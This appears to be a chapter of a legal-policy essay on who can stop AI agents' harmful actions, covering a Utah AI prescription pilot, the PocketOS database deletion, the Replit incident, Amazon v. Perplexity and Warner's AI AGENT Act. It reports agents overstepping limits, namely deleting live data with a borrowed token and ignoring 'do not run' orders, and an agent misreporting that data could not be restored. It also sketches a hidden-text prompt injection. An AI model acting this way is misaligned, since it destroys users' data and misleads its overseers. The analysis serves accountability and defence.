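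The pharmacist may know things the AI does not. Nau told Drug Topics that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while Doctronic can't. The pharmacist can also see the other medicines her pharmacy supplies to the patient. But she has less information for checking a new acne prescription, because she hasn't seen the photographs and a correctly written order for a common cream looks the same whether the patient has acne or another rash.

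Pharmacists have had few legal duties beyond filling prescriptions correctly, partly because the law assumes that a doctor has already weighed the risks. Utah's Supreme Court refused in 2003 to hold pharmacists strictly liable for properly filled prescriptions. But in *Downing v. Hyland Pharmacy* (2008), it allowed a negligence claim against a pharmacy accused of continuing to supply a diet drug after its withdrawal from the market. If no doctor has weighed the risks, patients' lawyers will probably argue that pharmacists should check more. The pilots don't pay pharmacists for extra checks, and the state wants to change their routine as little as possible.

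### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state in a letter to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They objected that the AI would authorise prescription renewals without the necessary clinical oversight, and warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override the duty to protect patients. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the state had no financial interest in the outcome. It also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

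The first reply addressed the immediate worry but not the larger one, since the plan is to stop having a doctor approve every renewal. In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the board still wanted the pilot halted. The board's role is advisory, so it couldn't require this. The state now consults a working group of board members about new proposals.

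Other critics worry that patients will see their doctors less often. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see the patient, and may find an unrelated problem during the visit. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist, told Drug Topics that psychiatric medicines may need adjusting after a sudden life event, which he doubts an AI would handle. Nau added that a patient's regular doctor might not learn of a renewal without looking for it. The pilot limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, which partly addresses the concern about missed visits.

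Doctronic's strongest reply is that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. If so, the AI's long list of questions should often be compared with a doctor's hurried signature or no treatment, and it might be an improvement. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, says people are right to worry about medical AI that nobody can control, and that his company built the programme "to be the opposite". That is fairly persuasive for a few acne creams, but it would be much less so for new prescriptions of blood thinners.

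### The AI company and the pharmacist compared

| Test | AI company | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the action in time | Yes, its own system writes the prescription | Yes, before the patient receives the drug |
| Can stop it | Yes | Yes, by refusing to supply the drug |
| Can tell harmful from harmless | Fairly well, if the patient's answers are complete | Well for doses and known interactions, poorly for diagnosis |
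| Is hard to bypass | Partly, since a patient can change her answers or use another service | Mostly, since another pharmacy will also have a pharmacist |
| Has reason to act and means to pay | Yes on liability, but its funds or insurance may be small | Yes, through her licence, her employer and insurance |

The AI company resembles the self-driving entity in Britain, because it vouches for its own system's decisions. The pharmacist is a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense. She didn't choose the drug, but the patient can't lawfully get it unless she or another pharmacist dispenses it. But she has customers waiting, and her employer earns money by filling prescriptions. She may check a prescription more carefully if it's labeled as AI-issued, or she may assume that the company's doctor has already checked it. Utah could find out by recording how often pharmacists question AI renewals compared with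 ordinary ones. Once the second phase begins, Doctronic must track how often pharmacists send its renewals to a doctor.

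## The PocketOS deletion and what each supplier could have stopped

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. No person was in a position to check the deletion first, the way a pharmacist has to check an AI-issued prescription. PocketOS was the deployer, the coding tool Cursor was the agent platform, and the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The tool provider that erased the data was Railway, a cloud host.

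### Nine seconds on a Friday

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a login credential that didn't match. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway.

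The agent needed an access token for that, a long password that programs use. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed the agent to delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so these seemed to be gone too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

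When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety instructions it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because the model wrote it afterwards, but a wrong guess about the environment would fit the other events.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Three months of reservations and new customer accounts were missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newest customers were no longer in his database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

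More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It could, because it also kept off-site "disaster backups" in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. On Monday 27 April, Railway's chief executive told him that the data was safe, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the recovery was apparently complete. The remaining harm was mostly lost time and business, and part of it fell on the rental firms, which had chosen neither Cursor nor Railway.

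### Did Railway offer narrower tokens?

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a less powerful token. Crane wrote that Railway gave customers no way to limit a token to particular operations, environments or resources, so every token was "effectively root", able to do anything. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, lists four levels of access. An account token, the kind PocketOS had, opens everything the customer has. A workspace token opens one workspace, and a project token opens one project or one environment within it. The fourth, OAuth, lets an outside app act for a user with only the permissions the user has granted.

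That list contradicts Crane on projects and environments, but he seems to have been largely right about operations, because the first three levels restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. If PocketOS needed to change the domains of its live service, a token limited to the live environment would have been enough, but that token could presumably also have deleted the live volume.

Abdelwahab also conceded that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than needed. Crane complained that he received no warning. Both accounts suggest that an ordinary customer could easily leave a powerful token on a computer without knowing it.

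A narrow token can replace part of the informal veto because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement when the agent acts. If a token can only change domains, an agent that finds the token can't use it to delete a disk, however badly it has misread the task. But somebody has to predict what access the agent will need, and a person in a hurry will choose the broadest option, much as users switch off permission prompts. The host decides which option is easiest to choose.

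The host can also make tokens expire. Railway offers a separate connection for AI tools that issues short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk and asks the customer which projects the tools may access. The connection offers only a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab writes that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue", which claims too much because an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use. PocketOS's agent also didn't need this connection, because it had found an old token that worked without it.

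### A delay for people but not for programs

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its dashboard, the web page where they manage their services. When a program sent the same instruction through Railway's programming interface, the deletion took effect immediately and could not be undone.

The difference probably made sense when Railway designed it. People click the wrong button, whereas the programs that used the interface were mostly scripts. Engineers had written those scripts in advance and expected each command to take effect immediately. An agent uses the interface as a script does, but it chooses its own commands and can misunderstand the task.

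According to a reply in sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, the dashboard had long had a 48-hour delay before deletion, but the agent's command bypassed it. Within days of the accident, Railway extended the delay to the interface the agent had used, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

Engineers call this soft deletion. The host marks the volume as deleted but keeps the data until the time runs out, and the owner can cancel in the meantime. This restores the delay that the engineer in the storage example had while she waited overnight for her colleague's answer. Railway can delay every deletion, so it doesn't have to work out which ones are mistakes, the test that a cloud host is worst at. If a customer rents a disk for a year and then deletes it, two extra days add about half a per cent to the cost of storage, but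 each wrongly blocked action in the earlier over-blocking calculation cost the user $1,000.

A delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes because his whole service had failed. A firm that opens its old invoices once a month could miss a 48-hour deadline, so the host should also notify the owner. The agent's token must not allow it to cancel the delay. Some customers have good reason to want data deleted immediately, for example after storing a stranger's medical records by mistake, so the host may need an exception that agents cannot use.

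### Why one quick repair proves little

Railway could probably have prevented the loss from the volume deletion with less effort than any other company involved. The speed of its repair is poor evidence that tool providers in general can do the same, because Railway had already built the delay for its dashboard and spent those few days extending it. It also knew by then which command to fix. Before the accident, it would have had to go through every command in its interface and guess which ones an agent might misuse.

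The repair is also narrow, because an agent can empty a database with an ordinary database command and leave the volume in place. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the newer Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database it mistook for a test database, and that backups saved only part of the data. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A delay on deleting whole volumes might not have helped in either case.

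American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might then hesitate to make repairs. The dashboard's delay would be better evidence, since it existed before the accident and suggests that Railway already understood the danger and the remedy.

Railway acted without a court order, as opponents of gatekeeper liability could fairly point out, but it did so after a complaint had spread widely online. Crane says customers had been asking for narrower tokens for years. Concern for its reputation evidently made Railway fix a notorious accident quickly, but had not made it close the gap beforehand.

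### Railway

Railway received a valid command but could not see the conversation that led to it or know that the agent's task concerned a test system. It might have known that a running service was using the volume, and Crane complains that this appeared nowhere in the process.

He wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message or email. Typing the name would achieve little, because the agent can look it up. A text message would work, but it would also hold up every legitimate script that deletes something overnight. Delaying the deletion after the command would disrupt those scripts much less.

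Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". The company had publicised its connection for AI tools the day before the accident. Abdelwahab describes a philosophy of letting customers undo every action, and the interface plainly fell short of it. But Crane himself quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

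Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for their own backups and tells them not to keep their only copy of data on Railway. It excludes liability for lost data and caps other damages at 12 months' fees, though neither limit applies to gross negligence. PocketOS may have had a different contract. Railway's *Terms of Service*, which cover ordinary customers, also cap damages. In its current documentation, Railway advises customers to set up backups and practice restoring them, and it offers no service guarantee for its databases unless the customer arranges one.

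### Cursor

Cursor was in a better position to recognise the mistake. Its product ran the session, so it could connect a request about a test system with a search through unrelated files, a borrowed token and a command to delete a volume. A check at that point could have stopped the command before it left PocketOS's computer, or at least prompted a person to review it.

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which might damage live systems. Cursor also offered a Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit an agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Crane says this mode had failed in December 2025, when a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee admitted to a critical bug. PocketOS had also written its own safety rules for the agent, which the model read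 but did not follow. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems receiving its commands must enforce the limits. The incident supports his conclusion, though Cursor's software could also enforce some limits.

Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, anyone who turns on automatic execution accepts "all risks" of the code it runs, including data loss, and must provide their own safeguards and monitoring. Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS had turned it on. Cursor limits its total liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so a firm that paid $200 a month could recover at most $1,200. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that the company added a broader clause in June 2025 that makes users bear all risks of its AI's suggestions. ConductAtlas, which tracks such contracts, dates the current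 terms to January 2026, three months before the deletion.

Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November. SpaceX can afford to pay far larger claims than a start-up could, but this helps customers only if a court lets them recover more than the cap.

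### Anthropic

Anthropic's model chose the deletion and wrote the command. Anthropic could see what the model produced, though probably not the whole session, and it couldn't inspect the customer's files or disks. A developer in that position could screen the output for destructive commands, but like Railway, it would often have to guess whether the customer wanted them.

Training is the developer's more distinctive tool, because it affects every product that uses the model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published safety tests, gives failure rates for a test of destructive actions on live systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2%, and the later Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.8%. These results show that a developer can greatly reduce the problem, but the test situations were designed to provoke destructive actions, so the rates don't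 measure how often an agent deletes something in normal use. The deletions in July and September suggest that the problem persists.

Anthropic also had some warning about this model. It wrote in its February 2026 safety report that Opus 4.6 showed more "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" than its predecessor, though not enough to affect the decision to release it. NDTV reported at the time that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. The American Bazaar noted that the model had found and used other people's access tokens in Anthropic's own tests. It did something very similar at PocketOS two months later. A lawyer for the rental firms would argue that Anthropic could have foreseen the accident, and Anthropic would answer that it had published the risk so that companies such as Cursor could guard against it.

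Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to decide where human review of the model's output is appropriate. They exclude damages for lost data and cap other damages at 12 months' fees. The terms distinguish between the customer and the customer's users. Here the customer was probably Cursor, and PocketOS was one of its users. If so, PocketOS had not agreed to Anthropic's cap and would have to sue Anthropic without a contract between them.

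### PocketOS

PocketOS knew which data its customers depended on, and before the agent started, it could have kept the token off that computer or stored a recent backup with another company. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* blames PocketOS for using the agent on live systems instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. Crane says the task was in the test environment, but the token gave the agent access beyond it. In both accounts, PocketOS left the agent a way to reach the live data.

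During the nine seconds, however, PocketOS could do nothing. It had bought an expensive model and written safety rules, as suppliers advise, and it didn't know what the token could do. Its founder is a little like Elish's pilots, who were formally responsible for a machine but lacked the information to control it. But he had more time than they did, and keeping a separate backup is old advice that has nothing to do with AI.

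The rental firms would seek compensation from PocketOS first, since they paid it for a working service. Its contracts with them would affect how much it owed. A company that small might not survive a large claim, and the firms would then have to seek compensation from its suppliers.

### Where the contracts leave the loss

These contracts pass the job of checking from one company to the next. Anthropic leaves human review to its business customers, Cursor leaves it to its users, and Railway expects those same users to have their own backups. Each clause is defensible on its own, because the customer knows its own business best. But the last company in the chain may be a small firm whose staff never saw the command.

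Other suppliers have written similar terms. The *Enterprise Terms of Service* of Cognition, which also makes coding agents, leave evaluation and human review to the customer. In June, two months after the PocketOS deletion, the cloud host Vercel published *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026), which makes customers responsible for whatever an outside agent does with access they have given it. Vercel explains that it can't determine afterwards what a customer knew about. That is a reasonable argument about other companies' agents, but the clause that ConductAtlas reproduces also disclaims losses caused by Vercel's own AI features, which Vercel designs itself.

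Courts may not enforce such clauses. Even if they do, a contract between PocketOS and its suppliers can't by itself take away the rights of rental firms that never signed it.

### The five tests, company by company

PocketOS appears here for comparison only, because a deployer is not a gatekeeper.

| Test | Railway | Cursor | Anthropic | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the action in time | Yes, but only the command | Yes, with the session behind it | Partly, through the model's output | Only if someone is watching |
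| Can stop it | Yes | Yes, before the command leaves the computer | Partly, mainly through training | Yes, by limiting access beforehand |
| Can tell harmful from harmless | Poorly, but a delay makes this matter less | Fairly well | Less well than Cursor | Best of the four |
| Is hard to bypass | Yes, for deleting a volume | No, customers can use another tool | No, customers can use another model | Not applicable |
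| Has reason to act and means to pay | Reputation, but its contracts cap what it pays | Reputation, with a very low cap | Reputation, with a cap for its direct customers | Strong reason, perhaps little money |

Cursor had better information, but Railway could have prevented the loss more reliably. Either company could have stopped this deletion without the other's help, which is why it looks so avoidable in hindsight. If the command had been more ambiguous, Railway might have needed Cursor to tell it what the user had asked for, and the access token didn't carry that information.

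In an earlier accident, in July 2025, one company, Replit, supplied both the coding agent and the hosted database. The software investor Jason Lemkin was using them to build an application. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted live records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore them, but he found that he could, which is another reason to distrust an agent's account of its own mistakes. Replit could not blame another supplier, and its chief executive apologised. But it too added a safeguard only after the loss, when it began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

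### An agent that sends a defamatory email

Deleting data is an easy case because a host can keep a copy. Suppose instead a rental firm lets an agent handle its correspondence. A customer fails to return a car, and the agent confuses him with another man of the same name. It emails 40 other rental firms to warn that the second man is a thief.

The email provider handles the messages before anyone reads them and could refuse to send them. But it has only 40 properly written emails from an authorised account. It would have to know who kept the car to recognise the harm. A filter that blocked every accusation of theft would also block messages from real victims, insurers and lawyers, and the agent could still switch to another service.

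Railway's remedy, a 48-hour delay, doesn't work here either. If the firm sends 500 emails a day, 1,000 would be waiting at any time, including urgent warnings about cars that really are missing. Some email services let users cancel a message for a few seconds after sending it, but that helps only someone watching the screen.

Even a long delay might not reveal the mistake. When an agent deletes a company's disk, the company suffers the loss and can also cancel the deletion. The man accused in the email can't cancel it, because he isn't the provider's customer and doesn't know it exists. The rental firm could cancel it but has no reason to, because it believes the accusation. Once the other firms have read the email, nobody can take it back. An email provider that was strictly liable for such messages would probably refuse to carry agents' email.

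Limiting the agent's access is more promising than delay. The firm could give its agent a token that lets it write drafts but not send them, or one that lets it reply only to people who have already written. An employee would then have to approve any first message to a stranger, and such messages should be rare enough for her to read each one properly.

The agent platform could do more than the email provider because the platform has access to the booking record where the agent got the name. It could check the accusation against that record before sending the email, as the Munich court thought Google could have checked its summary against the linked pages. The court's reasoning also fits the platform better than the email provider because the platform's agent wrote the accusation. This check would miss the error if a clerk had entered the wrong name in the booking record.

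## Shopping agents and a marketplace's power to shut them out

Unlike an email provider, an online marketplace may gain a good deal by turning away a customer's agent, because an agent that shops for someone doesn't look at advertisements. A marketplace that refuses an agent for safety reasons may therefore also be protecting its revenue. An American appeals court considered one such refusal in 2026, in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI start-up Perplexity.

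### What Comet did in customers' accounts

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser, in 2025. It works much like Google Chrome, except that the user can switch on an AI assistant and ask it to shop. Smith (2026), writing for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explains that when a customer asks for an item such as paper towels, the assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page in her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Her own computer makes all the requests to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

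The two companies had already clashed over an earlier product. Kaba (2025), writing as Amazon's lawyer in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, says that in November 2024 Perplexity was buying goods for its users through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Customers risked trouble with returns because the accounts weren't theirs. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies agreed on terms. Comet's assistant then went into customers' own accounts, though the companies hadn't agreed on any.

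Amazon noticed in August 2025 that Perplexity's Comet was accessing its marketplace. Browsers send websites a short label, called a user-agent string, that identifies the program requesting a page. Kaba says Comet's label named Google Chrome. Amazon wanted the label to show when an agent was at work, and Perplexity refused. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August and that, according to Amazon, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the label in response. Amazon sued in November. It wrote in its complaint that "Perplexity's trespass involves code rather than a lockpick", while Perplexity called the legal threats bullying, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

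A label identifying Comet's assistant as an AI agent would have let Amazon block it. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not permit the company's AI products in its store, so Perplexity could reasonably expect that identifying its agent would end the service. That explains why Perplexity refused to label the agent, but the refusal also meant that Amazon could not easily tell a customer's own clicks from an agent's.

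### The customer said yes and Amazon said no

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information, and that this had cost Amazon at least $5,000 in a year. Customers had agreed to let the assistant use their accounts, so the dispute was over whether their agreement still counted as authorisation once Amazon had objected.

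On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, which is a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She had earlier indicated that it was a close call, but she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on a 2016 appeals decision against Power Ventures, a website that gathered people's social media contacts in one place. Power Ventures had caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook with its users' consent. It carried on after Facebook told it to stop, and the appeals court held it liable. By the same reasoning, Amazon can bar an agent from a shopper's account even if the shopper has given it access, because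 Amazon owns the computers that hold the account.

Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, put it on hold a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

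At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which it then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. Amazon answered that Safari only displays pages, whereas Perplexity's servers direct what the assistant does. Neither analogy fits well, because Safari doesn't choose which products to buy and burglars don't usually have an account holder's permission to enter.

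On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity and vacated the injunction. The three judges held that the customer accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as her tool, and that Perplexity did not enter those computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. They also worried that if using Comet on Amazon amounted to hacking by Perplexity, prosecutors might charge shoppers with helping. Because the act is mainly a criminal law, courts resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour.

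The judges therefore did not have to decide whether a customer's permission can override a website's refusal. Chesney's answer to that question may still matter in a case where the agent's provider accesses the site itself. Meta's shopping agent Muse, which launched in September 2026, could lead to such a case. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as running on a machine in Meta's cloud, not on the customer's computer. If that machine connects to Amazon directly, Meta will find it harder to argue that only the customer accessed the site. The customer's risk of a mistaken purchase is the same whether the agent runs in the cloud or on their own computer.

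The Ninth Circuit also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers most claims for harm. That was wise, because if courts extended to those laws the idea that the agent is simply the user's tool, a customer would have to answer for every step that Perplexity's servers chose. Much like the pilots Elish describes, she would be blamed for the actions of an automated system she had little control over.

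On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continued in the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, says Amazon is now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The Ninth Circuit had expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. But it is Amazon's customers who accept those terms, and Amazon has little to gain from suing them over their choice of browser.

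### What Amazon can see and stop

Amazon can see which pages a browser requests, what goes into the basket, the delivery address and the card used, but not what the customer asked the agent to do. If she wanted one pack of paper towels for under $20 and the agent orders six packs for $90, Amazon sees an ordinary order. Perplexity is better placed to notice the mistake. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the judges quoted, explains that the assistant may send Perplexity's servers both the user's instructions and information from the page.

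Amazon can stop a bad purchase in more ways than an email provider can stop a bad message. It can refuse to load a page, hold an order, cancel it before dispatch or take the goods back afterwards.

Reliable identification would help Amazon both see what agents are doing and stop them when necessary. If Amazon knew that an agent had placed an order, it could ask the customer to confirm an unusually large one. It could also notice that hundreds of complaints involved the same version of the same agent, and suspend only that version. Without identification, it has to guess from the way a visitor behaves, and a wrong guess can lock out a human customer. Amazon detected both Comet and Muse without their makers' help, but its employees spent many hours building tools to detect Comet, and Amazon says its first barrier against Comet lasted less than a day.

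A user-agent string is weak identification because the program that sends it can put anything in it. A fraudster's agent would also identify itself as Chrome. Amazon's robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, has a similar weakness. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file is not legally binding and that bots can ignore it. To keep out dangerous agents as well as honest ones, a marketplace would need identification that is harder to fake, such as a digital signature from a registered company.

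Even a perfect label shows Amazon only whose agent has arrived, not whether the agent has understood its instructions. A marketplace could also misuse the label by showing agents worse offers or turning all of them away. So a law that required agents to identify themselves, but didn't limit how marketplaces used that information, would mostly strengthen the marketplaces.

### A safety rule that protects advertising

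Amazon has serious arguments for a veto. Kaba cites security researchers who found that a single click could make Comet steal its user's data, and that Comet would follow an obvious phishing email to a fake site and ask the user for her bank login. He adds that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Constantin reports that an Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that outside shopping services should respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon called website owners "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

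The evidence Amazon gave the court was weaker. Perplexity pointed out that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the security problems, and said it had since dealt with them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The judges called Amazon's argument weak. But they were reviewing a temporary order, and Amazon may find better evidence before trial.

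Some of Amazon's other complaints have little to do with security. Kaba objects that Comet may miss the best price and doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Amazon also complains that Muse skips the personalised parts of its pages. Customers can judge for themselves whether an agent shops well, and stop using it if it doesn't. Amazon has a stronger claim to decide for them whether an agent is too open to attack, because they can't easily judge that themselves.

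Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertising, according to Atkins's *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026). Both motives are plausible. TechSpot puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68 billion in 2025, about a tenth of its total revenue. In May 2026, Amazon also began building its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Its restrictions also extend well beyond one start-up with a poor security record, as Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) lists measures against automated visitors from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

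Amazon would have a commercial reason to block even a perfectly safe agent, though this doesn't prove that the security concerns are a pretext. Suppose a marketplace earns $4 in commission on an average order, plus $2 from advertising when a person does the browsing (these figures are invented). It would earn $400 from 100 orders placed by agents. If it blocked the agents and 80 of those customers came back to shop for themselves, it would earn $480. Blocking earns more as long as more than two thirds of the customers return.

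A marketplace with advertisers and its own assistant may block too many orders from outside agents, whereas stockbrokers tend to block too few. Holding the marketplace strictly liable for those agents' mistakes would make this worse, because it would have another reason to exclude its rivals and a respectable excuse for doing so.

A regulator could look at how a marketplace treats its own agent. Amazon's concern about safety would be much more convincing if it applied the same security conditions to Alexa for Shopping and outside agents, and admitted any outside agent that met them. A regulator could also ask whether a milder measure than exclusion would work, such as asking the customer to confirm any agent's order over $200.

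### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, wants Congress to limit this veto. He introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, and it is now before the Senate's commerce committee. In June he had published a draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Warner's office, 2026), whose stated purpose was to promote competition and make it cheaper for people to switch between online services.

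According to an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill as introduced would give users of the platforms it covers the right to appoint an outside AI agent to shop, post or change account settings for them. The platform would have to admit the agent "on the same terms as a user" and provide an interface for agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms. It could not favour its own agent.

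In return, the agent's provider would owe the user duties like those of a trustee, and she could not waive them. It would have to follow her instructions, protect her data, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It would also have to keep records that others could audit, and it could not use her data for advertising. By contrast, under Cursor's terms, users accept all the risks of code that its agent runs automatically.

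Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, before using the interfaces. The FTC could remove a provider from the register for breaking the rules and seek penalties, which might increase with the number of users affected. A provider with a certificate from a recognised testing body would be presumed to comply unless someone showed otherwise. Langenbucher's doubts about new certification firms would apply here too.

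Platforms could still refuse agents access, but they would have to justify refusals and report them to the FTC, which could review them. They could also impose security conditions and revoke a malicious agent's access. If platforms may act before explaining why, they could cut off an agent that was emptying customers' accounts, but an honest provider might lose weeks of business waiting for the review.

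The bill would not directly settle the Comet dispute, because it assumes that agents will use a separate interface and does not cover agents that operate the customer's own browser. A separate interface would have safety advantages. The bill would have a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, find or develop ways for users to give consent that is limited in scope and easy to withdraw. For example, a customer might let an agent spend up to $100 on groceries but not change her delivery address. An agent inside her browser can potentially do anything she can, so it may have more power than its task requires, as the PocketOS agent did with its token.

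### A registered agent can still book the wrong hotel

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of someone who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. Suppose the booking is non-refundable, the agent is registered with genuine credentials, and the booking site has admitted it as the law requires. The hotel has kept a room free in good faith, and the agent's provider says the agent followed an unclear instruction.

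The bill does not allocate losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised, or settle when an agent's action binds the user to a contract. The duty of care would at least give the user an argument against the provider, and the records would show what she had asked for. But an FTC penalty would not by itself return her money, and whether her bank must do so depends on payment law.

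This gap is serious because the bill would weaken a marketplace's power to refuse agents, and with it a way to avoid the cost of their mistakes. A marketplace that has to admit agents needs to know whether it must also pay for the refunds. If it must, it will look for security conditions that few agents can meet.

### Agents that work for the user

The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar have proposed "agent advocates", which are agents that users control and that are independent of the large platforms. A marketplace has a reason to make its own assistant recommend sponsored products, whereas an independent agent could compare several shops and send the customer to the cheapest. Warner's bill would require platforms to admit such agents.

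But an agent independent of Amazon isn't necessarily loyal to its user. Muse belongs to Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, and a small start-up might accept commissions from sellers. The bill's ban on self-dealing addresses this conflict more directly than independence does. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties could push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. People who now get free services in exchange for their data might then have to pay for an agent or rely on the marketplace's.

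### Security objections to compulsory access

Davis Wright Tremaine raises the concern that every outside company the bill requires a platform to admit gives attackers another possible way in. Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face.

An agent can also be dangerous when its provider is honest. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent mistakes them for its user's. For example, a seller might add a line to a product page telling AI assistants to include a five-year warranty, written in white on a white background so that people don't see it. Registration with the FTC would not prevent this, because the provider has done nothing wrong.

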